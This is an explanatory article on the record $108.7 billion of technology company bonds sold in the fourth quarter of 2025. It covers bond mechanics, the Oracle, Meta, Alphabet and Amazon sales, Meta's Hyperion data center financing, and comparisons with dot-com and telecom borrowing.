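# The record $108.7 billion of technology company bonds issued in the fourth quarter of 2025

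## Corporate bonds and technology company finance before 2025

Technology companies sold a record $108.7 billion of corporate bonds in the last three months of 2025, roughly double the total for the previous three months. The figure comes from Moody's Analytics, an economics and data firm. The Washington Post made it public in January 2026 in an article that The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *Big Tech is taking on more debt than ever* (2026).

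### How a corporate bond works

A corporate bond is a loan to a company, divided into pieces that investors can trade. The company promises to pay interest on set dates and to repay the sum borrowed on a final date, the maturity. *What Are Corporate Bonds?*, a guide for small investors from the market's regulator, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), gives the example of a ten-year bond with a face value of $1,000 and a coupon of 4%. The face value is what the company repays at maturity, and the coupon is the yearly interest as a share of face value. The holder of this bond therefore collects $40 a year, usually in two payments of $20.

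Holders can sell the bond before it matures, and the price may differ from $1,000. A buyer who pays $900 still collects $40 a year, which is 4.4% of the purchase price, and also gains $100 when the company repays the full face value. The yield to maturity combines the interest and the gain into one annual return, here 5.31%. The yield falls as the price rises, so a buyer who paid $1,100 would have a yield of 2.84%.

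This trading affects the company's next bond sale, because investors will not accept 4% on a new bond if the company's old one yields 5.31%. It does not change what the company owes on bonds it has already sold.

A company must pay its bondholders interest whether or not it is doing well, and in a bankruptcy bondholders come before shareholders. If the company prospers, however, bondholders still receive only the interest and the face value. A lender to a company that is building data centers therefore earns no more from a spectacular success in artificial intelligence (AI) than from a modest one, but can lose part of the loan if the effort fails badly enough.

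### Who owns the bonds

Banks arrange the sale of corporate bonds. JPMorgan, for instance, led a very large sale for Amazon in March 2026, as Tracy (2026) reported for Reuters. The long-term owners are mostly institutions other than the "investment banks or private-equity firms" that the Washington Post article describes as the typical source of the money. Life insurers hold $3.4 trillion of corporate bonds and have been the largest institutional holders since the 1930s, according to *IMPACT FACTS* (2025), published by their American trade association, ACLI. Mutual funds held another $2.5 trillion in the third quarter of 2025, and pension funds for state and local government employees held $568 billion, according to the Federal Reserve's *Financial Accounts of the United States* (2026). Both of the Federal Reserve's amounts include some bonds of foreign issuers.

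On that wide definition, the market totaled $16.9 trillion at the end of 2025. Companies outside finance owed $7.9 trillion of it, according to a later release of the Federal Reserve's accounts. The $108.7 billion of bonds that technology companies issued in the fourth quarter equals about 1.4% of that $7.9 trillion.

The largest builders of data centers, known as hyperscalers, are Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. In Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*, Stefan Hepp, who teaches at the business school, counts about $520 billion of their bonds held by bond funds, insurers, pension funds and other institutions. These bonds are unsecured, meaning the companies have pledged no buildings or chips as collateral. Funds that track a bond index buy without judging the borrower. Quartz notes that they have to buy more technology debt as technology companies sell more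 of it, so people can end up lending to these companies through a retirement account without having decided to.

### Ratings, spreads and credit default swaps

Investors have several ways to gauge the risk that a company will default, or fail to pay interest or principal on time. The slowest to change is the credit rating, an agency's opinion of a borrower's ability to pay. A typical scale runs from AAA down to D, for default. The SEC's *Updated Investor Bulletin* puts the lowest investment-grade rating at BBB-, and bonds rated below that are called "high yield" or "junk". The boundary matters because some of the biggest buyers rarely buy bonds rated below it. According to ACLI, 95% of the bonds in life insurers' general accounts were investment grade at the end of 2024.

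The hyperscalers' ratings on this scale vary widely. Quartz lists Microsoft at AAA, Alphabet at AA+, Amazon and Meta at AA-, and Oracle at BBB. FactSet (2026), a financial data company, reported in July that the agency S&P had since cut Oracle to BBB-, the lowest rating above junk.

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how a borrower's credit risk compares with that of other borrowers. It does not cover the risk that a bond will be hard to sell or will fall in price for reasons other than credit. The borrower usually pays for the rating, which the SEC warns gives agencies a motive to be generous. The law requires registered agencies to disclose and manage this conflict of interest.

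The spread is the extra yield that a company's bond pays over a government bond of similar maturity, and it changes daily with market prices. If a ten-year US Treasury bond yields 4% and a company's ten-year bond yields 5%, the spread is one percentage point, or 100 basis points. Bank of America calculated that Oracle's spread widened by 48 basis points between 1 September and 14 November 2025, according to *Big 5 AI 'hyperscalers' have quadrupled their use of debt* (Edwards, 2025). On a new $1 billion bond, that would add $4.8 million a year in interest. The article also calls the 48 basis points a rise in Oracle's yield, but a company's yield can rise simply because government yields have risen. The spread excludes that effect and mostly reflects what investors charge for lending to the company instead of the government.

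Credit default swaps provide another measure of a company's credit risk. A swap is a contract between two investors, and the company whose debt it covers is not a party to it. The buyer pays a regular premium, and the seller compensates the buyer if the company defaults. At a premium of 100 basis points, cover for $10 million of debt costs $100,000 a year. The premium on Oracle's debt more than tripled after September 2025, according to figures from the Japanese bank MUFG that Quartz cites.

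That does not mean that Oracle became three times as likely to default. In *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, attributed the rise in hyperscalers' swap premiums partly to doubts about whether the data centers will pay off and partly to the volume of new debt. Lenders that hold more of a company's bonds want more protection, and their demand can push up the premium even if nobody thinks the company is more likely to default.

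### Gross and net issuance

Bond issuance is the face value of the new bonds that companies sell in a period. Gross issuance counts every sale, and net issuance subtracts the old debt that companies repay. A company that sells $10 billion of bonds and uses $6 billion to pay off maturing ones has gross issuance of $10 billion and net issuance of $4 billion, which is the increase in what it owes.

Barclays put gross US corporate bond issuance at $2.2 trillion for 2025 and expected net issuance to grow by 30.2% to $945 billion in 2026, according to Quartz. Those figures imply net issuance of about $726 billion in 2025, a third of the gross amount.

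Headlines about record bond sales nearly always use the gross figure, which measures how much new debt investors had to absorb. It doesn't show how much the companies' total debt grew, because some of the proceeds may go toward repaying earlier debt. Amazon, for example, was using the proceeds of its November 2025 bond sale both for investment and to repay earlier debt, a spokesperson told the Washington Post.

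### How technology companies paid for investment before 2025

For most of their history, the big technology companies had little need to issue bonds. The main corporate issuers were automakers, utilities and other heavy industries, which have to pay for plants long before the plants earn anything. Analysts told the Washington Post that the companies at the center of earlier technology booms, including the one in the 1990s, needed much less infrastructure.

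The hyperscalers paid for data centers, chips and other long-lived assets mainly out of operating cash flow, the cash a business brings in from customers after its running costs. Their businesses were profitable enough to cover this capital expenditure. According to *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), the five companies had historically carried substantially less debt relative to total assets than other US nonfinancial companies.

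The five companies' capital expenditure was $95 billion in fiscal 2020, according to FactSet. Their operating cash flow was $378 billion in 2023, according to Bank of America figures reported by Quartz. Quartz also reports a UBS calculation that capital expenditure took an average of 40% of operating cash flow over ten years, which left 60% for acquisitions, dividends, share buybacks and reserves. As late as fiscal 2024, the companies' debt grew by only $9 for every $100 of capital expenditure, FactSet found.

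The five companies sold an average of $28 billion of bonds a year in 2020–2024 and $121 billion in 2025, according to the usual benchmark, Bank of America's figures, as reported by Tracy. The asset manager Vanguard, which counts differently, puts sales at about $35 billion a year for the same period and $93 billion for 2025 (Baynes 2026, in *Economics and markets*). Sales in 2025 were therefore more than four times the 2020–2024 average by Bank of America's count and not quite three times by Vanguard's.

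One deal probably explains much of the disagreement about 2025. Bank of America's total includes $27 billion for a Meta data center in Louisiana, Edwards reported, and without it the total would be $94 billion, almost exactly Vanguard's figure. The deal does not explain why Vanguard's average for the earlier years is higher than Bank of America's. Both counts show hyperscaler borrowing rising, but whether it "quadrupled" depends on the count used.

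The five-year average also hides a sharp drop. A Vanguard chart shows that the five companies accounted for about 4% of all US investment-grade bond sales in 2020 and 2021, roughly 6% in 2022, and only about 2% in 2023 and 2024. Before its return in late 2025, Amazon had last sold investment-grade bonds in 2022, and Microsoft had not sold any since 2017, according to 9fin, a debt-market news service. Part of the jump in 2025 therefore reflects how little the companies had borrowed just before.

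### Why 2020 and 2021 were unusual

The Federal Reserve cut its main interest rate almost to zero in March 2020, when the pandemic shut down much of the economy, and kept it there until March 2022. By the summer of 2023 the rate was above 5%. Bond yields fell and rose with it, though not exactly.

A company that sells $10 billion of ten-year bonds at 2% pays $200 million a year in interest. At 5% it pays $500 million a year, which adds up to $3 billion more over the life of the bonds. The coupon is usually fixed, so a company that borrowed when rates were low kept its low rate after market rates rose. This gave even companies with plenty of cash a good reason to borrow.

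US corporate bond sales across all industries reached a record $2.197 trillion in 2020, then fell by a third to $1.463 trillion by 2022, according to the market news service MNI. Technology companies also borrowed heavily in this period, and after adjustment for inflation they borrowed more in 2021 than in 2025. Their borrowing in 2021 is weak evidence that they needed outside money, because they may have borrowed to take advantage of low interest rates. That motive is less likely to explain their heavy borrowing in 2025, when rates were higher.

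The investors who bought these bonds fared worse. Someone who paid $1,000 for a ten-year bond with a 2% coupon in 2021, and had to sell two years later when similar new bonds paid 5%, would have received about $805. The holder would have lost nearly a fifth of the price even if the company had kept its AAA rating and made every payment on time.

### The two Moody's divisions and Mark Zandi

Moody's Corporation owns two businesses, Moody's Ratings and Moody's Analytics. Moody's Ratings assigns credit ratings and earns most of its money from rating fees. Moody's Analytics sells data, forecasts and risk-management tools, and does not assign ratings. The company's accounts report the two separately in a note headed *SEGMENT INFORMATION*, which uses an older name, Moody's Investors Service, for the ratings business. *Moody's Corporation Names Christina Kosmowski as CEO of Moody's Analytics* (2026)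 describes Moody's Analytics as a "$3.6B division".

Moody's Analytics distinguishes its views from those of Moody's Ratings in its publications. *Macroeconomic Consequences of AI* (2026), a set of slides from its economics team, opens with a notice that the views in it are not those of Moody's Ratings. The Washington Post article is less careful. It credits the $108.7 billion figure to Moody's Analytics but then introduces Mark Zandi, who comments on it, as chief economist "for Moody's". A reader could easily conclude that the agency that grades Oracle's bonds had issued a warning about them. Moody's Ratings separately rated Oracle Baa2 with a negative outlook as of July 2026, according to FactSet. Baa2 is the agency's equivalent of BBB, and a negative outlook means that a downgrade is more likely than an upgrade.

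Zandi was still chief economist at Moody's Analytics on 23 November 2026, when NPR interviewed him for *Chief economist for Moody's Analytics on why Anthropic's IPO caused market volatility* (Martin, 2026). He trained at the University of Pennsylvania under Lawrence Klein, who won a Nobel prize for building mathematical models of whole economies. In 1990 he founded a forecasting firm with his brother and a friend, later called Economy.com, which Moody's bought in the mid-2000s. He gave unpaid economic advice to John McCain's 2008 presidential campaign, then advised the Obama administration on its stimulus package.

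He told the interviewer Barry Ritholtz, in *Transcript*, that he specializes in the economics of housing and housing finance. In 2005 he published an article calling for tougher oversight of the mortgage market, and before the financial crisis he briefed the Federal Reserve about the trouble he expected. He recalled that nobody there asked him a question and that he left wondering whether he was completely wrong. He said he had expected a problem, but not one as large as the crisis turned out to be.

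## September to December 2025: the bond sales behind the record quarter

Between 24 September and 17 November 2025, Oracle, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon raised $80.5 billion in the US bond market in four sales. Oracle's $18 billion sale came in the last week of the third quarter, so it is not part of the $108.7 billion. The other three sales make up a little over half of that total.

| Company | Date (2025) | Amount | Maturities | Spread over Treasuries | Orders |
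|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 24 September | $18 billion | 5 to 40 years | 75 basis points (5-year) to 137 (40-year) | nearly $88 billion |
| Meta | 30 October | $30 billion | 5 years and longer | 50 basis points (5-year) | about $125 billion |
| Alphabet | 3 November | $17.5 billion, plus €6.5 billion in Europe | 3 to 50 years (dollar bonds) | 107 basis points (50-year) | about $90 billion (dollar bonds) |
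| Amazon | 17 November | $15 billion | up to 40 years | about 85 basis points (40-year) | about $80 billion |

### Oracle: $18 billion in September

Oracle sold its bonds in six parts, and its *Final Pricing Term Sheet* (2025), an SEC filing, gives the terms of each. The coupons run from 4.45% on the 5-year bonds to 6.1% on the 40-year bonds. The six parts cost Oracle about $963 million a year in interest. All three big rating agencies rated the bonds at the BBB level, two steps above junk, and two had a negative outlook on the company.

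The banks running a bond sale usually offer a generous spread first, then narrow it if investors order more bonds than the company is selling. On Oracle's 40-year bonds, the banks started at about 165 basis points and finished at 137, according to Treasury & Risk's *Oracle Raises $18 Billion in Second-Biggest Bond Sale This Year* (2025). Orders peaked at almost five times the amount on offer. Such totals exaggerate demand somewhat, because investors who expect to receive only part of their order can ask for more than they want.

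The stated use of the money was "general corporate purposes", which could include capital expenditure, acquisitions and debt repayment, according to *Oracle Completes $18 Billion Senior Notes Offering* (2025), a notice from Simpson Thacher, the law firm that represented the banks. Oracle had little choice but to borrow. Its cash flow had turned negative in 2025 for the first time since 1992, and analysts did not expect it to turn positive again until 2029. It already had about $95 billion of long-term debt, and the research firm CreditSights estimated that it would need to issue around $65 billion of debt through 2028.

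Robert Schiffman, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, was not worried. He told Bloomberg, in an article that Treasury & Risk republished, that Oracle was building for customers who had already signed contracts. Those contracts are reassuring only if the customers can pay, and one customer, OpenAI, accounts for a $300 billion deal that Oracle disclosed in September. On the day of the bond sale, the premium for insuring Oracle's debt against default rose to its highest level since early May.

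Oracle sold no bonds in the fourth quarter, although the Washington Post article in The Philadelphia Inquirer lists it first among the companies taking on record debt. The article puts Oracle's bond sales for all of 2025 at $25.75 billion. Oracle sold $7.75 billion of that in January, according to S&P Global's *Oracle, Broadcom offerings drive YOY surge in IT capital market activity* (2026), and the remaining $18 billion in September. In early November, 9fin reported that Oracle was close to completing another $38 billion of debt for data centers in Texas and Wisconsin, but that money was to come from bank loans.

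### Meta: $30 billion in October

Meta's sale on 30 October was the largest corporate bond sale of the year. A day earlier, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had warned that the company would spend even more aggressively on AI in 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Sells $30 Billion of Bonds as AI Frenzy Fuels Record Orders* (2025). Investors still placed about $125 billion of orders, the most for any corporate bond sale, according to Bloomberg's *Meta’s Jumbo Bond Sale Draws Record $125 Billion of Orders* (2025). The previous record was $120 billion, in 2018, when the pharmacy chain CVS sold $40 billion of bonds to help buy the insurer Aetna.

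Meta's sale had six parts. The five-year bonds had a coupon of 4.2% and a spread of 50 basis points, according to PitchBook's *Meta completes $30B bond deal amid AI investment surge*. Oracle had paid a spread of 75 basis points for the same maturity five weeks earlier. Meta told investors that the money would provide long-term funding for its AI and data center spending, according to The DESK's *Origination*.

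The sale doubled Meta's long-term debt, from $28.8 billion at the end of 2024 to $58.7 billion a year later (Meta, *Form 8-K*, 2026). It was the company's only issue of long-term debt in 2025, and the accounts list no repayment of earlier bonds, so Meta's gross and net issuance were practically the same.

### Alphabet: $17.5 billion and €6.5 billion in November

Alphabet, Google's parent company, borrowed in two currencies at the start of November. It sold $17.5 billion of bonds in the United States in eight parts, the longest maturing in 50 years. Investors ordered enough bonds that the banks could cut the spread on the 50-year part from about 135 basis points to 107, according to Treasury & Risk's *Alphabet Sells $25 Billion in Corporate Bonds* (2025).

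Alphabet's sale in Europe raised €6.5 billion, worth $7.48 billion at the time. The bonds had maturities of 3 to 39 years and were priced at 25 to 158 basis points over mid-swaps, the usual reference rate for euro bonds, so their spreads are not directly comparable with spreads over US Treasuries. Together with an earlier sale in the spring, the deal made Alphabet the biggest borrower in the euro market in 2025, Swissinfo reported. Selling in Europe gave the company access to more lenders when American investors were already buying a lot of technology debt.

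Alphabet expected capital expenditure of $91 billion to $93 billion in 2025, but the bond money was for more than data centers. 9fin reported that some of it would probably go toward the $32 billion purchase of Wiz, a cybersecurity company, and Alphabet could also use it to refinance debt.

### Amazon: $15 billion in November

Amazon set out on 17 November to raise about $12 billion in a bond sale and raised $15 billion. Its previous dollar bond sale, in November 2022, had raised $8.25 billion. Investors ordered about $80 billion, and the banks narrowed the spread on the 40-year bonds from 115 basis points to about 85, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon Attracts About $80 Billion of Orders for US Bond Sale*. Oracle had paid a spread of 137 basis points on its 40-year bonds.

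Amazon mentioned only investment and debt repayment to reporters, but its *Preliminary Prospectus Supplement* (2025), the legal document for the sale, also lists acquisitions, working capital and share buybacks as possible uses of the money.

Statements like these are weak evidence of what a bond sale paid for, because a company's cash is a single pool. If Amazon uses bond money to repay old debt, it has more of its own cash left for data centers. The size of the spending plans is better evidence. Analysts expected Amazon's capital expenditure to exceed $147 billion in 2026, roughly three times its 2023 level.

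### Who else borrowed in the fourth quarter

Meta, Alphabet and Amazon sold $62.5 billion of dollar bonds, which leaves $46.2 billion of the record unaccounted for. Alphabet's euro bonds would reduce the gap to about $38.7 billion if Moody's Analytics counts bonds in other currencies.

No other technology company's bond sale came close to these three in size. MUFG's *Top 10 largest IG deals in 2025 YTD* (2025), which covers investment-grade dollar bond sales up to 12 December, includes no other technology sale from the fourth quarter, and its smallest deals are $10 billion. It does include an $11 billion sale by a telecom company in November, which would count only under a broad definition of technology.

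The next identifiable technology borrower is CoreWeave, a much smaller one that rents out computing power for AI. In December it sold $2.59 billion of convertible bonds, which holders can exchange for shares. S&P Global found that North American information technology companies raised $5.62 billion in November and $10 billion in December from shares and debt combined. Nvidia's purchases of new shares in Intel and Synopsys made up $7 billion of the December total, so these companies' bond sales over the two months cannot have been much more than $8.6 billion.

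S&P Global's totals are too small to include Alphabet, Amazon and Meta. They are also slightly incomplete for other companies. They put Oracle's September sale at $14.5 billion, which is too low by exactly the size of its 30-year bonds. Even so, ordinary software and chip companies could have filled the gap only if October was extremely busy.

A better candidate is the $27.3 billion of bonds that paid for Hyperion, a Meta data center. Adding those bonds, Alphabet's euro bonds and CoreWeave's convertibles to the $62.5 billion gives about $99.9 billion. That total could be close to $108.7 billion by coincidence, and Hyperion's bonds are hard to classify because the borrower was not a technology company.

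### How Meta financed Hyperion

Hyperion is a data center campus under construction in Richland Parish, Louisiana. The buildings and their power, cooling and network connections will cost about $27 billion. Meta arranged for others to own most of the campus and borrow the money, and it will rent the finished buildings. It could have borrowed that much itself, since it borrowed $30 billion later the same month.

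The owner is a joint venture set up in October 2025. Funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, a private investment firm, hold 80% of it and Meta holds 20%, as Meta (2025) announced. Meta put in the land and the work already under way. Blue Owl's funds put in about $7 billion of cash at the start, and the venture paid Meta about $3 billion. Each side has promised to cover its share of the construction cost.

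Most of Blue Owl's money is borrowed. Beignet Investor sold bonds that mature in 2049, and the asset manager Pimco bought $18 billion of them, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Three AI Megadeals Are Breaking New Ground on Wall Street*. Blue Owl itself invested only about $3 billion. The Journal describes Beignet as the joint venture, but Clifford Chance (2025), the law firm that advised Pimco, says Blue Owl's funds raised the money to invest in the venture. Meta's announcement also places the debt on Blue Owl's side.

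The bonds exceed Blue Owl's share of the construction cost, which is 80%, or about $21.6 billion. Some of the difference may be meant to pay interest during construction, since Meta's rent does not begin until 2029.

Meta signed leases for the whole campus, but for only four years at first. It can renew them for up to 20 years in total, which would extend them to 2049, when the bonds mature. The initial commitment is $12.31 billion of rent, according to Meta's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q*. That averages $3.1 billion a year, which looks ample against about $1.8 billion of annual interest on the bonds for as long as Meta stays.

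To protect investors lending for 24 years in case Meta leaves in 2033, Meta gave the venture a residual value guarantee, a promise about what the campus will be worth. The guarantee covers the first 16 years of operation and starts at about $28 billion, then declines. For example, if Meta leaves when the guaranteed value is $20 billion and the campus would sell for only $12 billion, Meta must pay the venture the $8 billion difference, provided certain other conditions are met. The guarantee gives bondholders much of the protection of a loan to Meta, though it is conditional and capped.

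Two accounting judgments keep the debt off Meta's balance sheet. A company must include another entity's debts in its own accounts if it has the power to direct the activities that most affect that entity's finances. Meta concluded that those activities are finding new tenants for the campus and selling its buildings, and that it does not control them. It also judged that it will probably never have to pay under the guarantee, so it has recorded no liability. Meta discloses the most it could lose, which was $45.95 billion at the end of 2025. This includes the full guarantee, the rent, Meta's stake and its remaining share of the building costs.

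Meta's auditor, EY, accepted this treatment but listed it as a critical audit matter, a label for especially difficult judgments. IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026), an opinion column in a capital markets trade publication, asks how debt can be off the balance sheet while Meta carries so much of the risk. The column does not accuse Meta of hiding a debt problem, since Meta had no obvious need to make its borrowing look smaller. Meta says it chose the arrangement for speed and flexibility, and a company unsure how much computing it will need in 2033 does gain something from a four-year lease.

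Flexibility was expensive, however. Fortune's *Meta's $27 billion bet* (2025) reported that the bonds yielded 6.58%, although S&P rated them A+. Oracle, with a much weaker rating, had paid 6.14% for 40-year money a month earlier. When trading began, the Hyperion bonds rose by about ten points, or 10% of face value, according to IFR. This gave the buyers a paper gain of around $2.7 billion, which suggests that the borrower had offered a higher yield than it needed to.

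The same column doubts that other companies can copy the deal, because another auditor might reach the opposite conclusion. Meta at least seems willing to try something similar, since in March 2026 it approved a plan to contribute data center assets worth $1.48 billion to a third party so the two could develop data centers together.

### Why profitable companies borrowed

In the Washington Post article, the venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky asked, "If these companies are so profitable, why are they using debt?" He answered that the borrowing gives a sense of how large the spending is. Morgan Stanley's forecast supports him, since the bank expected the hyperscalers to spend about $3 trillion on data centers and other infrastructure by the end of 2028, and their cash flow to cover only about half of that.

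Meta's capital expenditure rose from 43% of its operating cash flow in 2024 to 62% in 2025. The company planned to spend $115 billion to $135 billion in 2026, compared with operating cash flow of $115.8 billion in 2025. Unless cash flow grew quickly, data center spending would use up almost all of it or exceed it.

In 2025 itself, though, Meta could still pay for its data centers, and it had $43.6 billion left after capital expenditure. But it spent $26.2 billion on share buybacks, $18.4 billion on taxes related to employees' share awards, $18.3 billion on stakes in private companies and $5.3 billion on dividends, about $25 billion more in total than it had left. The bond sale covered the difference, and Meta finished the year with $81.6 billion of cash and securities, slightly more than it had at the start. Without the bonds it would have had about $52 billion. So one answer to Kedrosky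 is that Meta borrowed to keep its reserve while continuing to spend on other things.

J.P. Morgan Asset Management defends this as good financial management. Cash in reserve lets a company respond to opportunities or trouble. Debt is also usually cheaper than equity, because shareholders are paid last and want a higher return for the extra risk. A data center earns money over many years, so it makes sense to pay for it over many years. The firm calculates that debt minus cash was below 5% of the total value of nearly every company at the center of the AI build-out. The firm is not neutral, because it invests in bonds for clients and its sister investment bank helped sell the Oracle, Alphabet and Amazon bonds. But the balance sheets support its claim that most of these companies could afford the debt.

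The argument about matching long assets with long debt is weaker, because it fits the buildings but not the equipment, which wears out sooner and takes much of the money. At the end of 2025, Meta owned servers and network equipment that had cost $98 billion and buildings that had cost $56 billion. At the rate Meta was writing off the equipment in early 2026, it would last about six years. Meta would then have to replace it six times during the life of a 40-year bond, and pay for each replacement while still paying interest on the bond.

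Mark Mahaney, who follows technology companies at the investment bank Evercore ISI, sees the bonds as a way to raise money without hurting the share price. Selling new shares would reduce existing shareholders' stake in the company. He also reads the borrowing as a sign that managers are "confident or cocky", since they have taken on payments that require steady cash flow.

Kedrosky and Mahaney could both be right, since a company can be confident about AI and also plan to spend more than its profits can cover. Mahaney's wording leaves open whether the confidence is justified, and a bond sale doesn't prove that it is, because overconfident managers would borrow too. His reading fits Alphabet, Amazon and Meta best, since they chose to borrow while they still had other options. It fits Oracle less well because the company's cash flow was already negative.

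### How bond prices responded

The new bonds sold easily, but prices of the companies' existing bonds fell relative to government bonds. Between 1 September and 14 November, just before Amazon's sale, Oracle's spread widened by 48 basis points, according to Bank of America, while Edwards reported that Meta's widened by 15 and Alphabet's by 10. These increases of 27% to 49% were much larger than in the investment-grade market as a whole.

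The spread on Oracle's new 30-year bonds rose from 125 basis points in September to 158 by 30 October, according to PitchBook. If Treasury yields had stayed the same, a bond bought for $990 would have fallen to about $947, a loss in five weeks equal to almost nine months' interest. The spread on an older Meta bond widened by 20 basis points during October, half of it on the day of the $30 billion sale. It was then 94 basis points, still below the 115 at which Meta sold the bond in August 2024.

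The quantity of new bonds, which Bank of America blamed, cannot be the whole explanation for the wider spreads. Meta sold far more than Oracle in this period, even excluding Hyperion, yet Oracle's spread widened three times as much. Investors may have been expecting much more debt from Oracle, but they also had reasons to doubt its credit. PitchBook mentions that profit margins in Oracle's AI cloud business were thinner than expected.

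The extra cost was trivial for the stronger companies. Fifteen basis points on $30 billion is $45 million a year, less than half of what Meta's operations brought in each day. Oracle was already spending more cash than it earned, and 48 basis points on the $65 billion CreditSights expected it to borrow would add $312 million a year.

Opinions differed on whether the widening would spread to other borrowers. Early in November, JPMorgan strategists thought spreads might rise a little further but found a larger selloff hard to imagine, because yields were attractive and company earnings were strong. Three weeks later, Morgan Stanley argued in Bloomberg's *Big Tech’s AI Debt Wave Threatening to Swamp Credit Markets* (2025) that technology companies might borrow as much as $1.5 trillion by 2028, which could widen spreads across the whole market. Peter Higgins, who runs bond investments at Shelton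 Capital, told 9fin that if savers began to withdraw money from bond funds while technology companies were still selling heavily, companies with no connection to AI would have to pay more to borrow or might not find buyers.

The strong orders were a poor guide to how the bonds would trade afterward. When Amazon sold another $25 billion of bonds in July 2026, Bank of America called their performance the weakest of any hyperscaler's new bonds since Meta's in October 2025, according to Fortune's *Amazon's $25 billion surprise bond sale dangled extra yield* (2026). This implies that Meta's bonds did poorly after the sale, even though they had attracted the largest order book in history.

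## December 2025: Zandi compares AI borrowing with the dot-com boom

At the start of December 2025, Mark Zandi predicted on LinkedIn that the ten largest AI companies would issue more than $120 billion of bonds that year, according to *Borrowing by AI companies represents a ‘mounting potential threat’* (Paoli, 2025). Readers asked how that compared with internet companies' borrowing before the dot-com crash of 2000, and he answered in a second post on 7 December.

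Zandi wrote that technology companies were issuing more bonds than in the late 1990s, even after adjusting for inflation, and were taking on new debt, not just refinancing what they already owed. He thought the borrowing "won't be their downfall" on its own. But if the companies disappointed investors and their share prices fell, "their debts could quickly become a problem". He called the borrowing a "mounting potential threat" to the financial system and the economy.

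Technology companies' bond issuance in 2025, excluding bonds that replaced old ones, was the highest ever before adjusting for inflation, according to the Finbold news article *Moody’s senior economist flags AI companies ‘mounting threat’ to the economy* (2025). After adjusting for inflation, it was only close to earlier peaks, such as the one in 2021, when interest rates were very low.

Three days after the second post, Zandi discussed share prices in a podcast interview, EconoFact's *The Uncertain and Uneven Economy* (2025). He considered the market overvalued and "bordering on frothy", but not yet as extreme as the bubble of 2000, even though AI companies' debt worried him. He expected shares to move sideways for a year, but thought a lasting fall of 15% to 25% was a real possibility.

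### The ten companies and the $120 billion

In its February 2026 slides, Moody's Analytics charts the annual bond sales of ten technology companies from 2016 to 2025: Alphabet, Amazon, AMD, Apple, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle and Tesla. These are almost certainly the same ten as in Zandi's first post. Zandi used the chart again in April, in *The Economic Outlook* (2026). Neither version gives a figure for any year, but the scale stops at $120 billion, so the final total for 2025 was probably no higher than that, a little less than he had predicted.

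Only five of the ten companies are hyperscalers. Of the others, AMD, Broadcom and Nvidia design chips, Apple mainly sells phones, and Tesla mainly sells cars. Zandi's $120 billion for all ten is easy to confuse with Bank of America's $121 billion for the five hyperscalers alone. Bank of America's total includes Meta's Hyperion data center. Zandi's must exclude it, because otherwise almost nothing would be left for the other five companies.

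In March 2026, *Top economist says companies are close to a 'Cortés moment' on AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) still described the ten companies as "on track" to issue more than $120 billion, although Zandi's prediction was for 2025.

The chart starts in 2016, so it cannot show how today's borrowing compares with the 1990s. Zandi made that comparison using a wider count of technology companies. The $108.7 billion figure is also based on a wider count.

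### Why it matters who supplied the money

Zandi pointed out that the internet companies of the 1990s had little debt and got their money from venture capitalists and from selling shares. Suppose a company raises $10 billion from shareholders and its business turns out to be worth $4 billion. The shareholders lose $6 billion, but the company does not owe them the money and can carry on. If it had borrowed the $10 billion instead, it would still owe all of it. It would probably default, and the lenders, who might be life insurers or pension funds, would lose about $6 billion.

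Shares in Cisco, which makes network equipment, fell by 75.8% between January 2000 and the end of 2002, according to *Wall Street's AI Borrowing Binge Looks Like the Telecom Boom* (Thoelcke, 2026). Cisco survived, but lenders can take control of a company that misses a bond payment.

A crash in AI shares could hurt businesses and workers with no stake in AI even if no AI company had borrowed anything, because people who lose money on shares spend less. Moody's Analytics estimates that spending by people who had grown richer from AI shares added 0.34 percentage points to US economic growth in 2025, compared with 0.18 points from investment in AI.

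A large debt also doesn't always put lenders in danger, because shareholders take the first losses. A business worth $1 trillion that owes $50 billion can lose 90% of its value and still be worth twice its debt. Lenders need to compare a company's debt with its value and earnings, which they can't do from Zandi's $120 billion figure alone.

### The telecom companies did borrow

Lichtenberg writes that stock investors absorbed most of the losses when the dot-com bubble burst. That fairly describes the internet companies, but not the telecom companies that built the networks. US telecom companies issued more than $500 billion of bonds between 1996 and 2001, according to Quartz. They spent the money on fiber-optic cable, switches and wireless networks. The equipment makers Lucent and Nortel also lent customers money to buy their products.

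The borrowers were counting on extraordinary growth. Internet traffic was doubling about once a year, but a popular claim, which came partly from the telecom company WorldCom, was that it was doubling every 100 days. At that rate, traffic would grow almost 2,000-fold in three years, instead of eightfold.

Companies with unused cables cut their prices to win customers, and soon their revenue no longer covered their interest. Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy in January 2002, and WorldCom followed that July. The default rate on speculative-grade (junk) debt had peaked at 9.98% in 2001, according to Moody's. Telecom companies were the largest source of defaults for five years in a row, through 2004.

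Bond investors across the industry recovered just over 20% of what they had invested. WorldCom's bondholders received 35.7 cents on the dollar, in bonds and shares of the company that succeeded it. They lost money even though WorldCom listed $107 billion of assets against $41 billion of debt when it went bankrupt. Its network was worth far less than it had cost to build because the expected customers never came, and the company had also falsified its accounts.

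The telecom figures complicate Zandi's comparison. Telecom companies issued an average of at least $83 billion of bonds a year over those six years. Consumer prices have nearly doubled since then, so that is roughly $160 billion a year in 2025 money, more than the ten AI companies issued in 2025. But technology companies as a whole issued about that much in the second half of 2025 alone, so whether technology borrowing has overtaken telecom borrowing depends on which companies one counts. The comparison is also approximate, because the telecom total may include refinancing and today's bond totals leave out bank loans. Even so, Finbold's statement that AI borrowing "far exceeds" that of internet and telecom companies looks too strong.

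### How today's borrowers differ

Telecoms are the better parallel for the spending, because they also borrowed to build expensive infrastructure before they knew how much of it customers would use. But most of the hyperscalers are much safer borrowers than the telecoms, many of which never made a profit. Bank of America expected the five hyperscalers to bring in $577 billion of operating cash flow in 2025 and to owe $433 billion, according to Quartz. They could have repaid that debt in about nine months if they had stopped investing and put all their cash flow toward it. Since 2023, their cash flow had grown by 53% and their debt by 22%.

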